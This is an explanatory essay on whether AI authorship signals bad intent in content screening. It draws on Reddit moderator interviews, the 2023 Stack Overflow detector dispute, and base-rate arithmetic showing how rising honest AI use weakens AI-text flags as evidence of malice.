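# Machine authorship as a sign of bad intent in content screening

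## Why screeners treat machine authorship as a warning sign

Content screening means deciding which incoming items to let through, such as forum posts, emails, songs, bug reports and news stories. Moderators, spam filters, editors and reviewers seldom have time to examine an item in full, so they rely on signs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many have also looked for signs of machine authorship, meaning that an AI model wholly or largely produced the item. They often treat machine authorship as a warning that the sender means harm or is acting in bad faith. Whether they are right depends on how many malicious senders and how many honest ones use AI, and both numbers vary between settings and over time.

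A forum moderator describes one such decision in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a thread among people who run sites on the forum software Discourse. Members were opening topics that read more like a thesis than a conversation. Policing these topics took too much of a small team's time, and some members argued back. So the moderator had an AI model scan new members' topics in key categories and flag any that showed signs of AI generation. The member gets a polite explanation, and a human moderator can release the topic if the flag is wrong.

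Suppose a moderator opens one of these topics and finds fluent English, tidy headings and a two-day-old account. The member may be a spammer giving a new account some history, or someone who writes poor English and wanted help with it. The AI flag (a screener's or detector's verdict that an item is machine-made, which may be wrong) looks the same in both cases. The moderator in the thread calls the flags very accurate, but that accuracy is about authorship and doesn't show what the members intended.

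### A ban, a quality test and an intent test

There are three different rules under which the moderator might remove that topic, and arguments about AI content constantly run them together.

Some communities ban AI work however good it is. Their moderators infer nothing from machine authorship, because it is itself the offence. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen volunteer moderators of Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate communities called subreddits. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts told them that AI content defeats the purpose of a place where writers go to practise.

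Bans of this kind reflect local taste and don't predict anything, so they can't be judged for accuracy. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) sorts subreddits into those that prohibit AI content outright, those that allow it on conditions (such as one AI post per user per week), those dedicated to it, and those whose rules don't mention it. On r/aianimeart, every submission must be AI-generated, and on r/aiArt, members may not question whether an image came from an AI tool.

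A moderator who uses machine authorship as a sign of low quality is predicting that the answer is wrong, thin, or irrelevant. Authorship serves as a proxy for quality because it is easier to observe. The prediction can fail, and does so more often as models improve. Lloyd and colleagues expected this in 2023, when most of the moderators in their study still considered AI posts low quality.

The remaining rule treats machine authorship as a sign of bad intent, meaning an intent to deceive, defraud or abuse. When members of the Python programming language's forum were debating whether to ban ChatGPT answers, one contributor to *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* warned that people and bots could post such answers to build up a trusted account and use it for spam later. Machine authorship is a proxy here too, but intent is quite separate from quality. Someone preparing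 an account for spam does better by posting helpful answers than bad ones, so a moderator who checks only whether the answers are correct will approve the account. Bad answers aren't reliable evidence of bad intent either, because many people post them in good faith.

Each rule calls for different evidence. Testing the quality rule means checking the answers, while testing the intent rule means finding out what the senders were trying to do, which is much harder. All three rules also require a screener to establish first that a machine made the item, and the screener can get that wrong.

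### Why the inference once looked reasonable

Before ChatGPT, it was fairly safe to infer bad intent from machine authorship. A moderator of r/Zelda, a subreddit about a video game series, told Lloyd and colleagues that the team had long found spam accounts posting comments that were copied and pasted or "markov-generated". A Markov generator builds a sentence by choosing each next word from among the words that followed the previous one in some sample text, so its output is coherent for only a phrase or two. That was enough for a spammer who only needed an account to look active, but useless to anyone with a real question about a game.

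Scammers also had more to gain from cheap generated text than honest members did. A scammer needs hundreds of posts and expects most of them to fail, so cheaper posts help far more than they would help an honest member, who writes one post and wants it to be good. While generated text was cheap and bad, it was useful for abuse and very little else. Machine authorship therefore had a high likelihood ratio, meaning it was many times more common in malicious posts than in legitimate ones. No one seems to have measured the ratio; this is an inference from what the generators could do and what moderators remember.

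Effort also served as a filter. Some communities set a minimum length for posts, on the theory that a person who will write several paragraphs cares about the discussion. Lloyd and colleagues point out that such rules stop working once a model can write the text with no effort from the poster. In their example, moderators of r/changemyview, where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion, accused a poster of using AI. The poster replied that the subreddit required 500 characters, "so I just asked ChatGPT to do it". This explanation was probably honest, and no spammer of the Markov years would have given it.

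### Why intent is hard to observe

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru, Venkit and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) examines why screeners rarely succeed when they try to judge intent directly. Platform policies rely heavily on intent, so they can forbid a post from one account and allow the same words from another. Twitter's rules covered entities that "deliberately target" people with violence. Instagram may allow a hateful post if the user is sharing it to challenge it, and asks the user to make that purpose clear.

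Intent is a state of mind, and a moderator sees only what a person typed and whatever surrounds it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence threatening to kill someone who leaves the dishes again. ToxicBERT, a program that scores text for abuse, marks it as a threat. A housemate would not, because they know who is speaking, to whom, and how they usually talk, and the program lacks that context.

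The researchers then checked whether the people who build abuse detectors supply that context. They reviewed the papers behind 42 collections of labelled examples used to train detectors. Only 20 mentioned intent to the people labelling the examples, and 15 gave them any context, such as the rest of the conversation. Just three did both and also asked who the target was. Detection programs had the same gap. The most common kind of context they used was information about the account behind the post, which was used in 16 of the 168 papers describing such programs.

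Wang and colleagues propose, as one remedy, asking people their purpose when they post. A fraudster can lie, but the question might stop someone who is merely careless. They also acknowledge that some moderation systems disregard intent and act on observable harm. Anyone testing a sign of bad intent has to likewise count observable outcomes, such as frauds, false claims or invalid reports, though a false claim may be an honest mistake.

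Machine authorship appeals to screeners because it looks like a plain fact about the item, which a program could check in a second without knowing anyone's intent. But the intent that matters is that of the person who posted the text. A model can write the same paragraph for a scammer and for a shy newcomer, and nothing in the paragraph will show which of them posted it.

### What the Reddit moderators looked for

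The moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2023 already knew that both kinds of people were posting. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with 32 million members. Five believed that much of the AI content came from people who meant well and wanted to take part. On r/AskHistorians, for example, where the standard is high, people who didn't know enough to write a proper answer used AI, hoping to give a decent one. Three mentioned non-native speakers who wanted better prose.

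Other moderators described bad faith. Five, mostly from the biggest subreddits, saw people farming karma, Reddit's points for popular contributions, which give access to communities that require a minimum score. Four had seen AI text used to deceive members, for example in cryptocurrency scams. Three mentioned advertising campaigns and four mentioned pranks. These are counts of moderators who mentioned a motive, not counts of posts, and the researchers did not ask the posters themselves. The study therefore shows that honest and dishonest uses both existed by mid-2023, but not which was more common. Its sample also leans towards communities concerned about AI use, because the researchers recruited mainly from subreddits with rules relevant to AI.

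Twelve of the fifteen moderators looked for signs of machine authorship in the content itself, such as stock phrases, an argument that circles back to the same point, or a photograph that looks like the average of many photographs. Six looked at the account, especially for a sudden change in how the person wrote. Four relied on their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum noted that unknown French academic painters of the sixteenth century do not suddenly turn up. Four said that an account's age and history, long used to spot spam, still helped.

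Repetitive prose is evidence about who or what wrote a post, while a week-old account with a strange history is evidence about the person behind it. Account history already provided such evidence before ChatGPT existed, and much of what the moderators knew about abuse came from signs unrelated to AI.

Six also pasted suspicious posts into commercial AI-text detectors, but few trusted the results. One reported that the detector had flagged every poem, apparently because poems are short. The moderators of r/changemyview treated a detector's result as one check among several and tried to talk to the user before acting.

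The moderators worried more about the posts they never noticed. "We see the obvious stuff and we prune the obvious stuff", a moderator of r/news said, adding that there had to be a lot the team was missing. That subreddit had faced an organised attempt to sway a news story, using accounts that had built up karma through automated comments. Eight of the fifteen moderators also worried about members growing suspicious of one another. In a political subreddit, users had begun to accuse opponents of being AI, which the moderators treated as incivility.

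A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said that a written ban may stop ordinary users, if they read it, but "bots obviously don't read rules". If that is right, a ban deters honest AI users first, and the AI posts that still arrive come disproportionately from people who do not care about the rules. Machine authorship would then be a better sign of bad intent inside a community with a well-known ban than outside it. The study did not measure this, so it remains a conjecture.

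### The Stack Overflow dispute

All three rules applied on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its elected volunteer moderators faced a flood of generated answers within days of ChatGPT's release, and the site banned such answers in December 2022. In its announcement, quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT for constantly giving wrong answers*, the site said the answers were often wrong, looked plausible and took no effort to produce. But the ban applied regardless of quality, and users who broke it would face sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

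The penalty went further than the stated reason. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), a blog post, quotes site policy that let moderators suspend people for up to 30 days for pasting in GPT content, with or without warning. Suspending someone for a month without warning treats them as an offender, whereas a moderator who deletes a wrong answer is judging only the answer.

Some people who post AI answers probably do act in bad faith, in a small way. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 users, moderators and staff. They report that many newcomers were submitting AI answers with little checking to gain reputation points quickly, and that established contributors called this spam. Posting unchecked answers for points is careless and self-serving, but it is less serious than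 fraud, and whether it amounts to bad intent is debatable.

On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange privately ordered its moderators to stop suspending people for AI content, and it later published its full reasons (Stack Exchange, 2023). Staff had run AI-text detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, so any hit had to be a mistake. The detectors flagged 32% of the posts, give or take 6 points. When several detectors had to agree, they still flagged 12%, give or take 7 points. The company also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many GPT suspensions as their share of activity would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. It suspected that the detectors were penalising people who write English as a second language.

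From then on, only a freely given admission would count as proof of GPT use. Moderators could still suspend people who kept posting poor answers or who secretly promoted a product, but they had to justify the suspension by that conduct. In effect, the company was telling them to judge conduct directly instead of treating GPT use as a sign of bad conduct.

Philippe Beaudette, Stack Overflow's vice president of community, told IT Brew that the use of AI detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of users with little or no history on the site (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). He said the suspended users included people with original questions and answers.

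The moderators answered that the company had tested detectors, which they did not rely on. Several wrote beneath the published order that they went by posting speed and writing style, and used detectors at most to confirm a hunch. Zoe, a striking moderator in Norway, told DevClass that the company had shown bias in the detectors but, even after long discussions, had produced no evidence that suspensions were wrong. More suspensions in Pakistan might reflect more use of ChatGPT there. Hardly anyone volunteers a confession, so a rule that accepted no other evidence came close to repealing the ban.

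The moderators were right that a detector's error rate on old posts is not the error rate of people who weigh a detector alongside other evidence, or who ignore it. The share of suspended users who had never posted anything from ChatGPT would have settled the matter, and the moderators asked for that figure but did not get it. But they were confident in their own methods without having such a figure for them either, and a newcomer they wrongly suspended had little reason to stay and argue. The company's alternative was to judge quality, but its order did not address the time this takes. An expert may need several minutes to find the flaw in a plausible answer, and ChatGPT can produce another in seconds.

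The moderators went on strike in June. In August they and the company agreed on an interim policy. Stack Exchange withdrew the May order, which Beaudette called obviously flawed, and apologized to moderators who had read it as an accusation of racism. Under the new policy, the company would accept a finding of AI use if a moderator cited one strong indicator or several weak ones. The list of indicators stayed secret at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people evade detection.

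The strike was about more than error rates. Wu and colleagues trace it to years of resentment over decisions the company made without consulting its volunteers, including the removal of a well-known moderator in 2019. One former moderator told them that the same AI problem would not have led to a strike in 2015.

### The vocabulary of diagnostic tests

Both sides talked about "false positives" but often meant different things. Medicine has precise terms for this, which a made-up example can introduce. A clinic tests 1,000 people for a disease that 40 of them have.

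| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test positive | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Test negative | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of everyone tested who has the disease, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. In content screening, it is the share of screened items that are malicious. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the test flags, 36 of 40, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom the test flags, 48 of 960, or 5%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, 912 of 960, or 95%.

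A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely the result is to be right. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of positives who have the disease. Here it is 36 of 84, about 43%. The test wrongly flags only a small share of healthy people, but there are so many of them that the 48 false positives outnumber the 36 true ones. If 400 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same test would produce 360 true positives and 30 false ones, and a positive result would be right 92% of the time.

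In its order of May 2023, the company confused two of these quantities. It considered a moderator who acts when either of two detectors flags a post. If each detector flags 32% of the posts that people wrote, and both flag the same 12%, then at least one flags 32 + 32 − 12 = 52% of them. That is a false positive rate, and the company's figure of around 50% is a fair estimate of it. The company then restated the figure as the share of *flagged* posts that could be wrong, but that share depends on how much ChatGPT text was on the site. It would be 100% if nobody had used ChatGPT and close to zero if nearly everybody had.

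The r/news moderator, by contrast, worries about sensitivity. The bottom row of the clinic's table can show that the test missed four ill people only because the numbers are made up, so we know who is ill. A moderator who reviews flagged posts sees the equivalent of the top row and doesn't know how many posts were missed.

A positive predictive value must also be stated for a particular property. In the clinic, the only property is the disease. An AI flag involves at least two, machine authorship and intent to harm, and a post can have the first without the second. The company's test of old posts concerned only machine authorship, so it did not show how many of the people who did use ChatGPT were acting in bad faith.

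## How legitimate AI use changes what an AI flag is worth

A moderator who treats a flagged post as suspect infers first that a machine wrote it, and then that the person who posted it had bad intent. The first inference is wrong when the detector is wrong. The second can be wrong even when the detector is right, because honest people use AI too. The dispute at Stack Overflow was largely about the first inference. But once even a modest share of honest people use AI, most false suspicion comes from the second, and a better detector doesn't correct that error.

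### The two steps in symbols

Five numbers determine how much an AI flag reveals about intent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| π | Base rate: the share of all items that are malicious | 1% |
| m | Malicious-use rate: the share of malicious items that are machine-made | 50% |
| b | Legitimate-use rate: the share of legitimate items that are machine-made | 2%, 25% or 60% |
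| s | Sensitivity: the share of machine-made items that the detector flags | 95% |
| f | False positive rate: the share of items written by people that the detector flags | 0.5% |

The values are invented. Real detectors differ widely in f, and real settings differ widely in b.

Among the malicious items, a share m are machine-made, and the detector flags s of those. People wrote the other 1 − m, and the detector flags f of those by mistake. It therefore flags sm + f(1 − m) of all malicious items. By the same reasoning it flags sb + f(1 − b) of the legitimate ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the flag's likelihood ratio:

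likelihood ratio = [sm + f(1 − m)] / [sb + f(1 − b)]

The formula assumes that the detector has the same error rates on malicious and legitimate items, so the same s and f appear in the numerator and denominator. This is a strong assumption, and dropping it can move the answer in either direction, as later figures show.

To find the positive predictive value for bad intent, meaning the share of flagged items that are malicious, weight each group by its size:

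predictive value = π[sm + f(1 − m)] / {π[sm + f(1 − m)] + (1 − π)[sb + f(1 − b)]}

The same calculation is easier to do in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds after a flag equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises these to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (2015) calls such evidence "not at all diagnostic".

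The numerator of the likelihood ratio rearranges to f + m(s − f), and the denominator to f + b(s − f). When m equals b, the ratio is exactly 1, however good the detector is. When b is larger than m, any detector that works at all (s greater than f) gives a ratio below 1, and a flag becomes mild evidence of innocence.

A perfect detector, with s at 100% and f at zero, would give a ratio of m/b. An imperfect one gives a ratio between m/b and 1, so under the equal-errors assumption a flag can never be better evidence of intent than authorship itself. Since m cannot exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/b. If a quarter of honest messages are machine-made, that limit is 4, even if every scammer uses AI.

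When a news story about AI and crime reports that most scam messages are now machine-made, that is a claim about m alone. Readers can easily mistake it for the claim that most machine-made messages are scams, which also depends on b and π. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed in 1955 that their colleagues tended to make the same mistake, taking the probability of a sign given a diagnosis for the probability of the diagnosis given the sign.

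### One million messages

Suppose a platform screens a million messages, of which 10,000 are malicious. AI wrote 5,000 of the malicious messages and people wrote the other 5,000. The detector flags 4,750 of the AI-written ones and mistakenly flags 25 of the human-written ones, so 4,775 malicious messages carry a flag. That number stays the same in what follows because the malicious senders do not change their behaviour.

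The other 990,000 messages are legitimate. With b at 2%, 19,800 of them are machine-made, and the detector flags 18,810 of those. It also flags 4,851 of the 970,200 that people wrote. In total, it flags 23,661 legitimate messages and 4,775 malicious ones, so 16.8% of flagged messages are malicious. The table repeats the calculation for higher values of b.

| Legitimate-use rate (b) | Flagged malicious messages | Flagged legitimate messages | Likelihood ratio | Flagged messages that are machine-made | Flagged messages that are malicious |
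|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 4,775 | 23,661 | 20.0 | 83% | 16.8% |
| 25% | 4,775 | 238,838 | 2.0 | 98.5% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 4,775 | 566,280 | 0.83 | 99.6% | 0.8% |

In the first row, a flagged message is about 17 times as likely to be malicious as the average message. In the second, it is twice as likely. In the third, it is slightly less likely than average, while unflagged messages are more likely to be malicious, at 1.2%. In that case, a moderator who reviews only flagged messages would find more abuse by reviewing the same number of messages chosen at random.

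At b = 2%, 83% of flagged messages are machine-made, and 20.2% of machine-made messages are malicious. Multiplying the two gives 16.7%, and adding the 25 malicious messages that people wrote and the detector flagged by mistake brings the malicious share of flagged messages to 16.8%. At b = 60%, 99.6% of flagged messages are machine-made, but only 0.8% of machine-made messages are malicious.

In this example, the likelihood ratio would be 95.5 with no honest AI use, but it falls to about 9 when b reaches 5% and to about 5 when b reaches 10%. The flag therefore loses nine-tenths of its original strength while people still write 95% of honest messages. A moderator who saw that nearly everyone still writes their own messages could easily conclude that not much had changed.

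A better detector would recover little of this. At b = 2%, a perfect detector would raise the share of flagged messages that are malicious from 16.8% to 20.2%. At b = 25%, the share would stay at about 2.0%. False positives are the main problem only while honest AI use is very rare. In this example, the detector flags as many honest AI users as honest people who wrote their own text when b is about 0.5%. Above that level, most of the innocent people flagged did use AI, so telling a moderator that the detector was mistaken would not clear them.

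### Why the detector looks better as the sign gets worse

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions for the same reason. When b goes from 2% to 60%, the detector flags about 543,000 more messages. Almost all of these are machine-made, but none were sent with bad intent. The share of flagged messages that are machine-made rises from 83% to nearly 100%, even though s and f stay the same, because the machine-made share of all messages has gone from 2.5% to 60%.

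Moderators will find it hard to notice that an AI flag has become a weaker sign of bad intent, because they can rarely check intent. They can sometimes check authorship, by asking the member or by looking at how quickly the posts arrived. If they audit their flags for authorship, they will find more and more members who admit to using ChatGPT. Each admission seems to justify the flag, but honest members are more likely to admit it than fraudsters.

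Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, proposed the term "Barnum effect" for personality descriptions that fit a patient largely because they would fit nearly anyone. One example was a report that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others, which is hard to fault but gives the clinic almost no information. A high rate of correct AI flags can be similarly uninformative, though the comparison isn't exact, because a good detector does separate machine-made text from the rest even at b = 60%. Someone who knows only that 99.6% of flags are correct can't tell how much of that accuracy comes from the detector and how much from the fact that most messages are machine-made anyway.

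### Two changes that share a name

People who maintain classifiers use "prevalence shift" to mean a change in the mix of incoming items. Here the term covers two different events. Fewer malicious items may arrive (a fall in π), or more honest people may use AI (a rise in b), which makes machine-made text more common.

A drop in malicious messages or a rise in b can leave a moderator with the same poor results. If the number of malicious messages in the first row of the table drops from 10,000 to 1,000 and b stays at 2%, the detector flags 478 malicious messages and 23,876 legitimate ones, so 2.0% of flagged messages are malicious. The percentage is the same in the second row, where the number of malicious messages stayed at 10,000 and b rose to 25%. A moderator who tracked only this percentage could not tell which change had happened.

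The likelihood ratio differs between the two cases. It is still 20 after π falls, so the flag multiplies the odds of malice by as much as before and looks weak only because malice is now so rare. After b rises, the ratio is 2, which makes the flag weak evidence of malice.

Checking only a riskier group makes a flag much more useful when the problem is a low π, but helps very little when the problem is a high b. Suppose the moderator checks only new accounts that post links, and 10% of their messages are malicious. If m and b are the same in that group as elsewhere, a flag with a ratio of 20 makes it 69% likely that a message is malicious. A flag with a ratio of 2 makes it 18% likely, which is not much higher than the 10% likelihood without the flag.

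The ratio can also recover if b falls, as it might where a written ban deters mainly honest members. Suppose a ban cuts honest AI use from 25% to 5% and malicious use only from 50% to 45%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 2 to about 8. Nobody has shown that bans have this large an effect, but the example shows that b depends on the site and its rules, so a figure for the whole internet may be badly wrong for one forum.

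### What medicine learned about changing patients

The sensitivity and specificity of a medical test also change with the patients being tested. A clinic therefore can't count on getting the right predictive value by taking both figures from a published study and plugging in its own base rate. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (2017) recounts that Ledley and Lusted, who helped bring this arithmetic into medicine, treated both figures as depending on the disease and not on the population a clinic serves.

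Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain one reason in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Few markers are specific to a single disease, so false positives come from conditions that resemble the target. For example, B type natriuretic peptide, which doctors measure in the blood to help diagnose heart failure, may also be raised in kidney failure and in pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs). If a clinic starts to see many more kidney patients, a larger share of its patients without heart failure will test positive. The test's specificity for heart failure then falls, even though the laboratory measures the peptide as well as before and the patients with heart failure have not changed.

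A rise in b works the same way. Machine authorship corresponds to the raised peptide, bad intent to heart failure, and honest AI use to kidney disease. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (2009) says there is much evidence that specificity varies with the other conditions found among patients who don't have the target disease. When the flag is used as a test of intent, its false positive rate is sb + f(1 − b). This is 2.4% in the first row of the table, 24% in the second and 57% in the third, while the detector's own false positive rate, f, stays at 0.5%.

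A test's sensitivity or specificity can differ between groups of patients without changing what a positive result means. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call any such difference a spectrum effect. They reserve "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratios also change, and with them the probability of disease after the test. Among 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests, they found that several factors produced the effect but only some produced the bias. By their definitions, rising honest AI use causes spectrum bias, because it raises the false positive rate while leaving the sensitivity to bad intent unchanged, which lowers the positive likelihood ratio.

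Medical researchers also warn that a test can look more accurate than it is when the controls in a study differ from the patients it will be used on. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary family doctor who reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, who had bad knees but healthy throats. It found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested people from the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has a bacterial infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time on the first study's figures and 50% of the time on the second's.

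Screeners can make the same mistake by choosing convenient controls. Comparing recent scam messages with honest messages from before November 2022 in effect sets b to zero. In the million-message example, this would give a likelihood ratio of 95.5 and a prediction that 49% of flagged messages are malicious. If b is really 25%, the true share is 2%.

Medical evidence weakens the claim above that a fall in π leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. In one simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, where disease is a matter of degree and the test has some random error, the ratio rose as the disease became rarer. The pattern is less regular in real data. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), which found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. For AI flags, the ratio stays the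 same only if the malicious senders who leave are like those who remain. If a crackdown drives off the crude spammers who paste in raw ChatGPT output, m and π both fall, and each fall weakens the flag.

The assumption of equal errors is also doubtful. Suppose m and b are both 50%, so the formula gives a ratio of 1. If malicious senders disguise their AI text so that the detector catches only 60% of it, the ratio drops to 0.63, and a flag becomes evidence of innocence. If honest users edit their AI text instead, and the detector catches only 60% of it, the ratio rises to 1.6. Both cases are plausible. In both, authorship carries no information about intent, and a flag is informative only because the two groups edit their text differently.

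### When a flag justifies acting

Even in the best row of the table, where the detector seldom errs and honest AI use is just 2%, the predictive value is only 16.8%. The cause is the low base rate. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) is the classic treatment of this problem. At the time, psychologists used tests to make serious decisions about patients, and judged the tests by whether scores differed between ill and healthy people. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than giving every patient the likelier label. Someone who knows only how common a condition is can do that, and will already be right most of the time. Nobody could check whether most published tests met this standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

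Meehl restated the results a year later with examples. A test finds 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly picks out 15% of the others, in a hospital where one patient in ten has brain damage. A positive result is then right only 37% of the time. In general, a positive result is more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the condition. With one malicious message in a hundred, those odds are 99 to 1. Even with no honest AI use, the flag in the million-message example has a ratio of 95.5, which is too low.

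In another of his examples, 10% of patients are psychotic, and a sign picks out 85% of them and 15% of the rest. A clinic that followed the sign would be wrong about 15% of its patients, compared with 10% if it called nobody psychotic. A platform that deletes whatever the detector flags can also make more mistakes than one that approves every message. Approving everything produces 10,000 mistakes in a million messages. Deleting the flagged ones, with b at 2%, produces 28,886, of which 23,661 are honest messages deleted and 5,225 are malicious messages missed. Deleting flagged messages therefore nearly triples the number of mistakes, even though the flag is informative, with a ratio of 20.

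A more sensitive test can make matters worse too. Meehl imagines improving an index of schizophrenia so that it catches another 20% of the schizophrenic patients and wrongly flags only another 5% of the others. If one patient in ten is schizophrenic, the new version correctly identifies 20 more patients in every 1,000 and mislabels 45 more. A forum makes the same kind of trade when it lowers its detector's threshold to catch posts it fears it is missing.

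The same problem arises with intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network's activity records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson works through a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the system catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, it produces one false alarm and two real ones a day, so 66% of alarms are genuine. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and 2% of alarms are genuine. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than the ability to recognise intrusions. Several systems whose published results he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example required.

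He also considers how false alarms affect the people who answer them. There were no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Burglars, he notes, have long been able to exploit this, since guards who are used to false alarms respond slackly to a real one. At b = 25%, 98% of flags are false alarms about intent. Moderators who notice this will stop checking flags and miss the other 2%, while those who don't will go on treating honest members as suspects.

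Some intrusion detectors look for known kinds of attack, and others treat anything unusual as suspect. Treating AI text as a warning sign resembles the second approach, which works only while the honest majority keeps to its habits. Axelsson suspected that the largest evaluation of his day had made its entrants look better than they were, because the organisers had introduced new attacks between training and testing but, as far as he could tell, no new harmless traffic. A detector that had learned too narrow a range of normal behaviour would therefore never have been tested on traffic that was both new and harmless. Axelsson's engineers could hope to lower their false alarm rate by building a better system, but better engineering would not remove the 24% false alarm rate for intent at b = 25%, because it comes almost entirely from correct detections of honest AI users.

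So far every mistake has counted the same, which is seldom right. Meehl observes that his inequalities are easy to correct once someone says how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with an umbrella. Getting wet costs 47 units of annoyance, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 15. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it at home costs 0.3 × 47 = 14.1 on average and taking it costs 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so it is better to take it, even though rain is unlikely. The break-even chance of rain is 15/(15 + 47), or 24%. For a flag the rule has the same form:

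act if the probability of malice exceeds (cost of acting against an honest item) / (cost of acting against an honest item + cost of missing a malicious one)

The threshold therefore depends on the action. If suspending an honest member does as much harm as letting three spam posts through, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and every row of the table falls far below it. If holding an honest post for an hour does a twentieth of the harm of one missed spam post, the threshold is just under 5%, so holding flagged posts makes sense when b is 2% but stops making sense well before b reaches 25%. A rule that was sensible when a forum adopted it can thus become a bad one as b rises, even if the rule, the detector and the spammers' behavior stay the same.

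When a flag only leads a moderator to read the message, it takes up the moderator's time. To find one malicious message, a moderator has to read about six flagged messages when b is 2%, 51 when b is 25%, and 120 when b is 60%. A moderator who picked messages at random would have to read 100.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) looks for a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. When few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them. Waiting makes sense for a forum if more evidence about a flagged member is likely to turn up in the meantime, and whether it helps depends on the kind of evidence.

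### Adding a weak sign to other signs

A sign too weak to act on alone may still change a decision that other signs have made close. Each new sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Vrieze gives the example of a clinic where 25% of patients have a disorder. One positive test with a ratio of 8.75 raises a patient's probability of having it to 74%, and a second with a ratio of 14 raises it to 98%.

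Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so signs can be scored in points. With base-2 logarithms, one point doubles the odds that a message is malicious. At a base rate of 1%, a message starts at −6.6 points, and at zero it is as likely to be malicious as legitimate. The AI flag is worth 4.3 points when b is 2%, 1.0 when b is 25% and −0.3 when b is 60%. Suppose a week-old account is ten times as common among malicious messages as among legitimate ones, which makes it worth 3.3 points. With b at 25%, a flagged message from a new account scores −6.6 + 3.3 + 1.0 = −2.3, a probability of about 17%, compared with 9% for the new account alone.

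The points add up like this only if the signs are conditionally independent, meaning that among malicious messages, those from new accounts are as likely to be flagged as the rest, and the same holds among legitimate messages. Vrieze remarks that independent and valid tests are rare, and signs may be correlated to a different degree in ill people than in healthy ones.

AI flags and new accounts could easily break the condition. The Reddit moderators said their honest AI users included non-native speakers and people who didn't know enough to write a proper answer. If such people are more often newcomers than regulars, b is higher among new accounts than across the whole site. Say it is 50% among honest newcomers, the same as m among malicious ones. Once the moderator knows the account is new, the flag adds no information, and the right answer is 9%. A moderator who adds the points anyway gets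 17%, a mistake that harms newcomers who needed help with their English.

Repeated flags on one account are not independent evidence of bad intent, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied. Suppose that each member either always uses AI or never does, and that m and b are the shares of malicious and honest members who use it. A second flag then mostly confirms that the member uses AI. With b at 2%, one flag has a likelihood ratio of 20, and two flags have a ratio of 25, not the 400 that multiplying would give. That 25 is m/b, and even ten flags don't raise it. With b at 25%, the ratio levels off at 2. Running the same post through several detectors has the same limit, because agreement among them makes the moderator surer only that a machine wrote it.

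## AI-text detectors tested on posts that people wrote

The million-message example used a hypothetical detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of the text people write. Published rates for real detectors range from zero to 100% and vary widely even for a single tool. The simplest way to measure the rate, which Stack Exchange used, is to run a detector on text written before modern language models existed.

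### How detectors work

Most detectors score a text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI text.

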